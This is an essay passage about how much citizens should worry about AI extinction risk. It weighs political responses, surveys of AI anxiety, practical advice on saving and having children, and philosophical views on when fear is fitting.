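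In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. It also outlined a law that would require testing and audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but no such law binds its competitors.

Senator Sanders, an independent, and Congressman Casar, a Democrat, have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would halt development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty modelled on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius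 to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

Congress has not passed Sanders and Casar's bill. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the September recess until members had agreed on safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Two weeks later, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before November's elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) says that members of the new Congress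 are inclined toward heavy regulation but that any law must survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override.

**Trump's response.** Within days of Coxon's resignation, Trump dismissed warnings of extinction and said his priority was to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) describes a series of posts on 14 September in which Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

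Two weeks later Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page accord. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Yet in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

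Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers managed the risks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

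The compact is still a proposal. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham will host the G20 summit in Manchester next November. That is about a year away, and Amodei thought a swarm of agents might become able to seize the internet sooner than that.

### Who moved whom

Coxon's warning came before both the September poll and the bill from Sanders and Casar, so the bill can't simply be a response to that poll. It wasn't simply a response to Coxon either, because the two lawmakers had called for a ban five days before he resigned, after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). Other polls had already found widespread concern in 2025. The same politicians faced the attacks, the insiders' warnings and the coming elections within a few weeks, so dates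 alone can't separate their effects.

Both of the reasons Amodei gave for slowing down were technical. This is some evidence that public opinion did not motivate him, though a chief executive would be unlikely to admit it if it had. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules, because data centres were unpopular, people were panicking about doom, and legislators had noticed that they could win votes by cracking down. If that is right, public concern can influence companies through the threat of laws, even if those laws never pass. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

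Burnham's case fits the division-of-responsibility argument best. He said he had drawn his conclusions from talks with AI company leaders and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies these risks. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute had told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A cyberattack that the government suspected AI had assisted had also just shown how vulnerable the work and pensions ministry was. Much as with the asteroid 2024 YR4, a leader responded to warnings from specialists, and there is little sign that voters had demanded it. So it is too strong to say that governments act only under public pressure. But Burnham has not yet had to force a company to do anything it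 opposes.

Trump's response is the clearest evidence that public concern isn't enough to change policy. A majority of Americans saw at least a moderate risk from AI, but he called the idea a hoax. Basu describes the later accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. Its terms required little of the companies. Voters may have had some influence on Trump's decision to hold the ceremony, but their concern did not lead to a law.

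Ambitious politicians are the best sign of electoral pressure. Fortune reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed out AI proposals in September, and that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Politicians often act on what they expect voters to care about at the next election, so a bill can be a response to the public even if it is introduced before polls show concern.

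Politicians also influence what the public thinks. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's views. If Republicans become less concerned about AI after Trump's posts, the change will be stronger evidence of his influence on them than of their influence on him.

The nuclear freeze shows that insiders and the public can influence policy together. Forsberg was a specialist, and so was Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the White House. Molander went on to found Ground Zero, which organised a week of events across America in April 1982 to show that cities had no defence against nuclear war. These specialists supplied the arguments for a mass movement whose votes worried McFarlane. Coxon's warning could work in the same way, but only if people who heard it start to vote on it.

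### What this does to the argument for not worrying

The division-of-responsibility argument depends on governments and companies reducing the risk. The evidence suggests they will take easy steps on expert advice alone, such as setting up a committee or giving evaluators access. Steps that would heavily burden powerful companies, or that a president opposes, probably need pressure from voters as well. If so, widespread concern helps society reduce the risk, and citizens who ignore the matter leave part of that work undone.

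Voters who care about AI then also protect those who don't, so people can free-ride on others' concern. Barak doesn't say that citizens may ignore the risk, but this free-riding is a serious problem for anyone who does.

The pressure on politicians comes from people who would change their vote over AI. A million more frightened people who wouldn't change theirs would add very little, so it doesn't follow that everyone should be alarmed. In the imaginary district above, the politician's interests reversed once about 2% of the supporters would vote on AI. Real districts will differ, and a determined industry can spend money to raise the number needed.

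It is harder to say whether people need to feel worried before they will vote on an issue. In a series of experiments, Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian found that anxious people looked for more political information but also paid more attention to threatening news. Anxious people can want protection without knowing which policy provides it. Trump's argument about losing to China also appeals to fear, and someone who finds that prospect more frightening than extinction may vote for faster AI development. Informed voting therefore matters at least as much as strong feeling. People can make AI one of their top voting issues after calmly looking at the evidence, as many do with taxes or schools.

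### Evidence that would settle it

At least one experiment has shown that legislators respond to public opinion. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators in their study. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could repeat the experiment with an AI bill, telling some legislators how many constituents agree with it and others how many would change their vote over it. If only the second message worked, that would mean the priority voters give the issue matters more than whether they agree with the bill.

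Another test is to compare members of Congress who are running again with those about to retire, who hear the same warnings from insiders but won't face another election. Suppose support for an AI law rises from 10% to 30% among members who are running again, and from 10% to 25% among otherwise similar members who are retiring. The warnings and other shared influences would then account for about 15 points of the 20-point rise among members running again, and electoral pressure for about 5.

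The best evidence on companies and presidents would be private records from September 2026. If Anthropic's drafts show that Amodei had settled on his plan before Coxon resigned, the public reaction to Coxon can't have caused it. If the drafts show staff discussing polls and the threat of a crackdown, Berkowitz's explanation becomes much stronger. Historians had to wait years for officials like McFarlane to talk about the nuclear freeze.

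Pollsters could test whether worry is necessary by following the same voters through the 2028 campaign and asking separately how often they worry about AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how high AI ranks among their reasons for choosing a candidate. If calm voters who rank AI highly switch candidates as readily as worried ones, informed concern is enough. If hardly anyone ranks it highly without worrying first, the case for public alarm is stronger.

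## What worry costs, and how far to change one's life

If calm citizens will vote on AI as readily as frightened ones, worry has little benefit to outweigh the unhappiness it causes. That unhappiness seems an obvious reason to worry less, and the division-of-responsibility argument relies on it, but there is little evidence of how large it is. Most researchers and pollsters ask about AI in general, so their results mix people who fear the end of humanity with people who fear for their jobs.

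### What people tell therapists and pollsters

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that her clients now regularly bring up fears about AI, even those outside the technology industry. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) also quotes the therapist Mark Wilkes, who calls the feeling "techistential dread" and describes it as the vertigo of not knowing whether the next advance will help people or hurt them. These accounts show that some people are distressed enough to seek help, but not how many, because therapists mostly meet people who have already decided they need therapy.

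The word "existential" adds to the confusion because its older sense concerns what gives a life its purpose. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, keeps hearing the question "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. That question is existential in the older sense, and someone can ask it while feeling sure that humanity will survive.

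According to a popular statistic, one in four Americans is anxious about AI. The figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, whose article on coping with AI anxiety invites readers to book an appointment. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 republished the article with the figure in the headline (*Survey*, 2026). But in Thriveworks' own *2026 Pulse on Mental Health Report* (2026), 21% of 2,000 American adults named "increasing use of AI" as a source of anxiety. More named money (48%), politics and global events (38%), work and job security (29%) and crime (25%). Someone afraid of losing their job to AI could have chosen either AI or job security. No option mentioned extinction. The survey also took place in March, six months before Coxon resigned.

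Other polls give much higher figures. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) found that in April, 53% of Americans were somewhat or very anxious about emerging technologies including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Including people who were only "somewhat" anxious probably explains a good part of the difference. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That question covers extinction but measures concern rather than worry, and the two polls that asked about anxiety didn't ask about extinction.

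### How much harm the anxiety does

The largest study to compare AI anxiety with mental health has the same gap. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025 for *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*. Participants rated 21 statements from 1 to 7, and the average total was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147. People with higher scores had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and of general anxiety (0.34), and were slightly less satisfied with their lives (−0.16). AI anxiety shares about a tenth of its variation with depression, and about a tenth with general anxiety (the square of each correlation).

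Eight of the 21 statements are about learning to use AI or keeping up with it, including a fear of reading the instructions. Others cover jobs, laziness, misuse and creepy humanoid robots. The closest to extinction is a fear that AI might get out of control and malfunction. An engineer who was terrified of extinction but comfortable with computers might give a 7 to the three statements about AI causing various problems, getting out of control and making robots independent, and a 1 to the other 18. That would total 39, far below the average. Retired people had some of the highest scores, although they have no jobs to lose, so the scale may be measuring discomfort with new technology as much as anything else.

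One survey also can't show whether fear of AI makes people depressed or depressed people fear more things. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, concludes that the evidence of cause is limited and that AI anxiety isn't a diagnosis of its own. Jo thinks it is better understood as a source of stress that can make existing problems worse. Thriveworks also cites an American study of more than 20,000 adults in which heavier users of AI had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but that study was about using AI, and many heavy users may not fear it.

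Jo distinguishes fear of catastrophe from fear of losing one's job, and the difference matters for treatment. A psychiatrist has to judge whether a fear is realistic or out of proportion to the threat. For job loss, they can look at whether employers are replacing people in the patient's occupation. The judgment is harder for extinction, because experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of thousands. Jo also recommends teaching people about AI, since those who understand it better tend to be less anxious. This may well help a retiree who is nervous about chatbots, but it is less promising for fear of extinction, because some of the most frightened people build the systems. It makes more sense for the psychiatrist to look at how the fear affects the patient's sleep, work and relationships, which Jo also advises.

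Research on climate change comes closer to the question because it concerns a danger to humanity as a whole. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. It found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, for example their sleep, eating or concentration. Those who reported harm could have had a few bad evenings or a serious illness. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues compared 25 countries and found that in most of them, people with stronger negative emotions about the climate had more symptoms of insomnia. Both studies surveyed people only once, so, like the German study, they can't establish cause and effect.

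Kari Poikolainen and colleagues asked Finnish high school students about their fear of nuclear war around the start of the 1991 Gulf War and contacted them again five years later. Those who had often been afraid had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder such as depression. Since the fear came first, the later illness can't have caused it, but some teenagers may have been prone to both. It would be reasonable to expect frequent fear of extinction from AI to be similarly bad for people, though the Finnish figure doesn't measure that effect.

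### Worry that does some good

Researchers who study fear of crime have a useful way to tell whether worry is worth its cost. Jonathan Jackson and Emily Gray, in *Functional Fear and Public Insecurities About Crime* (2010), surveyed Londoners and asked those who worried about crime three further things:

- whether they took precautions
- whether the precautions made them feel safer
- whether the worry or the precautions made their lives worse

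About a quarter of the worried people took precautions, felt safer for it and reported no loss in quality of life. Jackson and Gray call this functional worry. It resembles ordinary problem-solving, as when someone thinks about burglars, fits a better lock and goes to bed. The other kind of worry lowers quality of life, or at least does not make people feel safer.

It is hard to name a precaution that would protect someone from extinction. Stored food and water would help in a long power cut or a pandemic, and an AI disaster might take either form, but they protect people only from disasters that leave survivors. The RAND team thought an AI set on extinction would have to kill even isolated communities, so moving to a remote farm would only delay death. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz was asked which steps a worried person would never regret, such as stocking up on canned goods. He answered that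 any such steps were ones they should have taken anyway. He suggested staying flexible and learning to code, though his advice came before AI could do most routine programming.

Jackson and Gray's test also measures whether people *feel* safer. Someone who stockpiles tinned food might pass it while facing the same risk of extinction as before.

People can vote, donate, write letters or change jobs, and these actions protect everyone by a tiny amount instead of protecting one household by a lot. The crime test doesn't quite fit them, because it counts only what worry does for the worrier. Someone who lies awake over AI, and therefore spends years on useful safety research, may be worse off while everyone else is slightly safer. That worry did society some good if the person would not have done the work without it. But worry that leads only to more reading about AI helps neither the worrier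 nor society.

### A reader who felt paralysed

*An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, posted in 2023 on the EA Forum, describes that kind of worry first-hand. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The post's author wrote marketing and other content for a living. She tried ChatGPT, began to fear for her job, and decided to learn as much as she could. Hinton had just left Google, and his interviews shifted her worry from "what if AI takes my job" to "what if AI kills me". She looked for someone less bleak, but the podcast she found was with Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than Hinton.

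She then spent a month searching for a moderate consensus among experts and didn't find one. By the time she posted, she was using every free second to look up people's estimates of doom. She compared this to having "received diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". Her friends and family thought the subject ridiculous. She was "paralysed by the thought that I really can't do anything about it", and found it hard to save money, look after her mental health or look for a job she liked.

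So her belief that she had no control, which Barak offers as a reason to stop dwelling on doom, was what upset her. Barak could answer that she had accepted only half of his advice, since he also tells people to get on with their lives. But people can't always stop worrying, even when someone has shown them that it is useless.

The replies disagreed about the risk, and gave her several kinds of advice:

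- **Look at who is talking.** One commenter compared her question to walking into a Bible study, full of doubts about hell, and asking for help from people more righteous than herself. People who join such a forum already tend to find its arguments persuasive. This commenter suggested starting with the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose estimates were much lower.
- **Limit the reading.** Someone who worked on 80,000 Hours' job board told her to set aside a fixed time each day for her research and to see friends who were good at distracting her. They also suggested she replace the general dread with questions she could form a view on, such as whether governments would make safety tests compulsory.
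- **Find a way to help.** A former teacher who now worked on AI standards said the field needed writers, office managers and finance specialists as well as mathematicians. Another reader offered to talk about jobs. The 80,000 Hours worker warned, though, that working close to the problem might make her more anxious.
- **See a therapist.** Rumination and helplessness, one reply said, "aren't required responses to any beliefs about existential risk".

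A therapist could help whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Advising someone to find a way to help reduce the risk is riskier, because although it could cure their helplessness, they would have to take on more responsibility when they are already struggling. One commenter nearly changed careers because the philosopher William MacAskill had put existential risk this century at around 20%, and then learned that MacAskill had cut the figure to below 1%.

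The 80,000 Hours worker also recommended C. S. Lewis, who wrote after the Second World War that people should live in an atomic age as their ancestors had lived with plague and Viking raids. If the bomb came, they should be working, reading and bathing the children when it did. Lewis pointed out that everyone was going to die anyway, which is some comfort about one's own death but less about extinction, because people in a plague year could expect someone to survive them.

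The author thanked everyone and said the replies had helped her think the issue through. She didn't say whether she was sleeping better or had started saving again.

### Saving for a future that may not come

Zvi offers practical advice for people in her position. He considers it very likely that AI will destroy everything of value if people build a sufficiently advanced system soon, but he still thinks worried people should live mostly normal lives. A normal future may arrive after all, and living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month and then feels empty. People who have staked everything on the end of the world also find it hard to admit a mistake, and those who have ruined their health or finances will be less able to help if a chance comes later.

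The last of these reasons should matter even to someone who cares only about reducing the risk. Anna Salamon makes the same point about work in the collection *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022). She argues that borrowing from the future by working to exhaustion makes sense in a short emergency, but that for most people AI is not that kind of emergency.

Zvi wrote this in 2023, when he thought it plausible that AI would not transform the world in his lifetime. Many people now expect faster progress. He meant the advice to apply even to people who expected doom within the decade, because ten years is long enough for debt and neglected health to harm them. It is less persuasive for anyone convinced by Coxon's five years.

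He suggests saving most, but not all, of what one usually would for retirement. Savings are useful in strange futures as well as normal ones, and an American who becomes sure that the end is near can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus the tax due. He recalls that employees of RAND, who planned for nuclear war, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been so crazy given what they knew, but the war never came.

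How much less should a worried person save? A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, because someone with a 99% chance of surviving each year has about a 90% chance of surviving ten. If the chance over ten years is 50%, the yearly risk r satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.5,

so r is about 6.7%.

This works like an addition to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person marks down money they will receive later. If savings earn 4% a year after inflation, a saver should treat them as earning about 3% a year with the 10% risk, and as losing about 3% a year with the 50% risk.

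Saving is still worthwhile despite the second figure, because a retired person with very little money benefits a lot from each extra dollar. Suppose a 55-year-old has $900,000, including future earnings, to cover ten more years of work and twenty of retirement. For simplicity, assume that the money earns no interest, that extinction would come on their 65th birthday if at all, and that each doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount to their quality of life. The best plan is then to spend, each year after 65, the yearly amount spent before 65 multiplied by the chance of survival.

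| Chance of extinction at 65 | Yearly spending before 65 | Yearly spending after 65 | Kept for retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 10% | $32,100 | $28,900 | $579,000 |
| 50% | $45,000 | $22,500 | $450,000 |

If the risk of extinction is 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, the change in savings is hardly worth making a new plan for. Even someone who puts the risk at 50% should keep three-quarters of the savings they would otherwise have. A younger person has more reason to cut back if they expect the danger to continue. For someone three decades from retirement, the chance of reaching it is 12.5% if the risk is 50% in each decade, and 73% if it is 10% in each.

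The calculation leaves out what AI might do to the economy. If people survive and AI makes them much richer, they will need savings less, but if it takes away their wages, they will need them more. Zvi thinks having capital could be very important in some of these futures.

**Debt.** Zvi advises against large debts that the borrower never expects to repay, apart from a mortgage. Someone who borrows $10,000 at 7%, with everything due after ten years, will owe about $19,700. The expected repayment is $17,700 if there is a 10% chance of extinction before then, and $9,800 if the chance is 50%, so even a 50% chance does little more than cancel the interest. If humanity survives, the borrower must repay the full $19,700 while still covering living expenses. Most lenders also want monthly payments from the start, which makes the loan a worse deal.

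**Children.** Zvi thinks nearly everyone should still have children. He would rather exist for a while than never exist, and he thinks children make their parents' lives better and give them something to protect. He would reconsider only for a very small number of people uniquely placed to work on the problem. Calculation can't settle this, because it depends on whether a life that might be short is still worth starting. Justis, another writer in the collection, compares the risk with more familiar ones. A 2% chance of an AI apocalypse is about twice an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and a seventh of their chance of dying of cancer, and people have children despite both. This argument is meant for fairly low risks and gets weaker as the chance of doom in the near future approaches 40%.

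Zvi wouldn't hide the danger of AI from his children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not get to grow up. It would distress them, and they could do nothing about it.

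## Whether fear is warranted when it does no good

Zvi has a good reason to keep quiet about AI in front of his children, but that reason doesn't show that a child who found out and was frightened would be making a mistake. The division-of-responsibility argument doesn't show that a citizen's fear is a mistake either. She can accept that worry does her no good and still think she is right to be afraid.

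### Useful and fitting

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is morally acceptable or good for the person who feels it. An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly. Fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous, and envy when a rival has something good that one lacks. The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that an emotion isn't fitting because it would be wrong to feel it.

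D'Arms said in an interview with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, that a loyal friend shouldn't laugh at a cutting joke about you, but the joke may still be funny. He also said that someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound shouldn't feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, but the wound is still disgusting.

D'Arms and Jacobson were mainly concerned with moral reasons, but their point also holds for practical ones. Even if worrying won't help, that isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. If the risk of extinction is 10%, and 10% is enough to count as dangerous, then fear of it is fitting even if the fear is useless and ruins people's sleep. Yao, another philosopher, thinks some moral assessments of emotions don't commit the fallacy, but calling fear useless doesn't assess the danger at all.

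People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that because AI is dangerous, they ought to go around afraid of it. D'Arms and Jacobson hold that virtuous people won't fear everything fearsome, according to *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The fact that an emotion is fitting also doesn't settle how often to feel it. A parent's death never stops being sad, yet nobody has to grieve every day for the rest of their life. Someone who recommends worry therefore needs a reason to keep returning to the fear, as well as a reason for the fear itself.

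If LeCun is right that the risk is tiny, a citizen who fears extinction is afraid of something that isn't dangerous, and her fear doesn't fit. It may still be warranted, because she had good grounds for thinking it fit, such as the word of people who build the systems. Since nobody can check the estimates of the risk, the most anyone can claim at present is that their fear of AI, or their calm about it, is warranted.

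### How much fear is proportionate

D'Arms told Scarantino that cherries aren't dangerous just because you can choke on one. For something to be dangerous, the harm has to be likely enough and bad enough, and he thinks "enough" makes no sense apart from fear. A rational alien without emotions would adjust its actions smoothly to the expected value of each outcome and see no point in dividing the dangerous from the safe. Two parents can agree on a child's chance of concussion from heading a football and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. In D'Arms's view, they are disagreeing about whether it merits fear. Two people who both put the risk from AI at 10% can disagree in the same way.

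A comparison with risks people already live with makes this less arbitrary. The ordinary risks below are rounded and based on recent American life tables and death rates. The other columns add a risk of extinction over the same ten years.

| Age now | Ordinary chance of dying within ten years | With a 0.1% risk of extinction | With a 10% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% | 3.1% | 12.7% |
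| 5 | 0.15% | 0.25% | 10.1% |

For the 40-year-old, a 10% risk from AI is more than three times as large as all the ordinary risks combined. It gives her roughly the same chance of dying within ten years as a 60-year-old normally has. Most 60-year-olds make a will, see a doctor now and then and otherwise get on with things, and few people think they should live in fear. By that standard, a 10% risk deserves serious attention but not constant dread. A 0.1% risk is little reason for fear, since it adds about as much to her chance of dying as being five or six months older.

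The comparison is very different for a child. Even the 0.1% risk raises a five-year-old's chance of dying by two-thirds, and the 10% risk multiplies it by nearly 70. If a doctor told a parent that their child had a 10% chance of dying within ten years, the parent would be terrified, and few people would call that excessive. So two people can accept the same estimate and have good reason to feel quite different amounts of fear if one is thinking only of herself and the other is thinking of her children.

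These comparisons test whether someone's fears are consistent with one another, but they can't show whether 60-year-olds have the right amount of fear. Perhaps most people are too calm about ordinary death.

### Whether everyone's death is worse than one's own

The life tables also treat extinction as only a large number of separate deaths. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to think it would be worse than that. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people continuing to live after one's own death.

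Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, but nobody dies early. Scheffler conjectures that in both cases people would lose interest in much of what they now care about. Research on cancer would seem pointless if a cure were decades away, and so might political reform or writing a book. Yet people manage to live with the knowledge that they and everyone they love will die. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

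If he is right, extinction would be worse for a person than their own death alone. A 40-year-old who dies of a heart attack loses her remaining years, but what she was working on can still matter to somebody, which it couldn't if everyone died.

Not all the commentators in Scheffler's book are convinced. Harry Frankfurt replies that much would keep its value without a future, including music, friendship and relief from pain. Susan Wolf asks why extinction soon should make life seem pointless if eventual extinction does not. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Audiences laugh at him, although humanity probably will end one day.

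Scheffler's cases also differ from a 10% risk because his imaginary people know for certain that the end is coming. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate still thinks humanity has a 90% chance of getting through the decade, so her work keeps most of its point. Scheffler's argument gives her a reason to mind extinction more than her own death, and perhaps to feel sad about it as well as afraid, but not to live as though the future were already lost.

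### Fearing only what one controls

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher born into slavery in the first century, thought that people should not fear even their own deaths. In *The Enchiridion, or Manual, of Epictetus*, he divides the world into things that are in our power, such as opinion, desire and aversion, and things that are not, such as our bodies, property and reputation. He warns that someone who is averse to sickness, death or poverty "will be wretched", so he advises people to save their aversion for faults in what they do control.

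Epictetus's view suits the citizen who puts the risk at 10% fairly well. Humanity's survival is not in her power, so it should not distress her, but she can reasonably be troubled if she neglects voting and writing to politicians, which are in her power. Her vote will almost certainly not decide an election, but Epictetus would not mind, because only casting it is up to her.

So far this is practical advice, and it commits no fallacy. But Epictetus also believes that people who fear death are mistaken about what death is. Death "is nothing terrible", he says in *The Handbook*, another translation of the same work, because if it were, Socrates would have found it so. That argument is weak, because the calm of Socrates shows that a person can face death without fear, but not that death is no loss. Socrates was also about seventy and could expect his friends and his city to outlive him, which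 the citizen can't be sure of.

In *Be Not Afraid*, Paytas (2021) defends a view close to the Stoics' without denying that death is bad. He defines fear as bodily arousal and an urge to avoid a danger, where the urge would persist even if the person decided they ought to face the danger. Suppose a surfer sees a shark and wants to get back to shore. He is afraid in Paytas's sense if he would have to struggle against that wish on seeing a child to rescue, but not if the wish would vanish at once. Paytas thinks the struggle would show that the surfer is too concerned for his own safety.

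Paytas accepts that fear can be fitting but doesn't think this justifies it. Envy of a colleague's promotion can be fitting too, but a better person would be pleased for her. He also seems right that people can see a danger accurately without being afraid, since a calm citizen can know that the risk is 10%.

Paytas's complaint about self-concern is less persuasive for AI risk, because he deals only with threats to oneself. A mother who fears for her children isn't overvaluing her own safety. It's also unclear what running away from AI would involve, though avoiding the subject comes closest. A citizen who decides she ought to read about an AI bill, but keeps putting it off because the subject frightens her, nearly fits Paytas's idea of fear. Her fear does harm, since it leaves her less able to vote well.

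### Anxiety that leads to a decision

Charlie Kurth thinks that philosophers who prize a tranquil mind have been unfair to anxiety. In *The Anxious Mind*, Kurth (2018) describes anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty" and says it makes people notice a possible threat and try to find out more. One of his examples is the brain surgeon Henry Marsh, who still gets anxious after more than 400 operations. Marsh has to judge whether to cut away more of a tumour at the risk of damaging healthy tissue, and he says that "you stop when you start getting more anxious".

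Kurth is especially interested in practical anxiety, his term for the unease people feel about a hard choice. He imagines someone whose mother has Alzheimer's disease and is terrified of nursing homes, though her doctor recommends one. Anxiety makes this person look for alternatives. Kurth thinks it also reflects well on them, because it shows that they grasp what is at stake and how little they know. Someone who felt no unease would seem disturbingly detached from the decision.

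Some experimental evidence supports the claim about inquiry. Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, cite studies in which people read news stories that challenged their views on subjects such as immigration. Those who became anxious looked for more information, and with more open minds, than those who became angry. Kurth and Pihkala distinguish practical anxiety from existential anxiety, which one person they quote described as shaking "your entire foundation". They defend only the practical kind, and only when it is felt at the right time and to the right extent.

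A citizen who has just come to believe in a 10% risk fits Kurth's account well. She doesn't know whom to trust or what to do, and a little anxiety might get her to read the arguments, compare the candidates and decide whether to give money. After that, the purpose of the anxiety is less clear. Marsh can stop cutting, and the person with the sick mother eventually has to choose. The woman who posted on the EA Forum after a month of searching for an expert consensus had plenty of anxiety and inquiry, but no decision for them to lead to.

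She might have done better with a smaller question, such as which of two candidates to choose, because a few evenings of reading may be enough to answer it. No amount of reading will settle whether the risk is 10% or 1%. Kurth's defence works for anxiety about what to do, which can end, but not for years of worry about whether everyone will die.

### Believing in the danger without distress

Some people accept a high estimate of the risk but feel very little. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a long report on AI risk, described this in a 2023 essay. He first heard about the danger in 2013 and soon took the argument seriously, but he couldn't picture the danger or feel it in his gut. Nuclear war made him think of burning cities, but when he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives".

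Carlsmith used to treat his gut's calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong, and he still thinks that people who don't feel or act on a belief should ask why. But he now trusts his gut less, because people can feel calm about things they know are true. Soldiers have gone to war knowing that friends would die and been shocked when it happened. Everyone knows that they will die, but many people only take it in when a doctor shows them the scans.

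He suggests a test. If you expect to be much more frightened when you meet a far more capable AI, and you already expect somebody to build one, then some of that fear should count now. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart", and that you would put the risk of doom at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. Your estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%,

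even if your gut says 10%. A related rule is that nobody should see more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will one day be *x* times as high. Someone who says 0.1% should therefore be at least 99% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith found that he had failed a test like this himself. His report had put the risk at 5% by 2070, which implied a risk of only about 8% if the relevant AI systems were built, and he expected to be more scared than that when he saw them.

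The discussion so far concerns getting the estimate right, but Carlsmith warns that making doom more vivid isn't always helpful. A reply, *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, describes one person's experience of coming to feel what they already believed, including both the costs and the benefits.

Yudkowsky has the opposite combination, at least by his own account. Despite his near-certainty of disaster, he says that he stays calm. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, gives three reasons:

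- He writes fiction, and he considers going mad as the world ends a cliché that he wouldn't give to an intelligent character, including himself.
- He remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. He once met someone who wrongly thought they had been about to build a dangerous AI, and who then agonised over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because they had found "a new way of being the story's subject".
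- He simply decides to stay sane, and doesn't tell himself that a breakdown would be the natural response.

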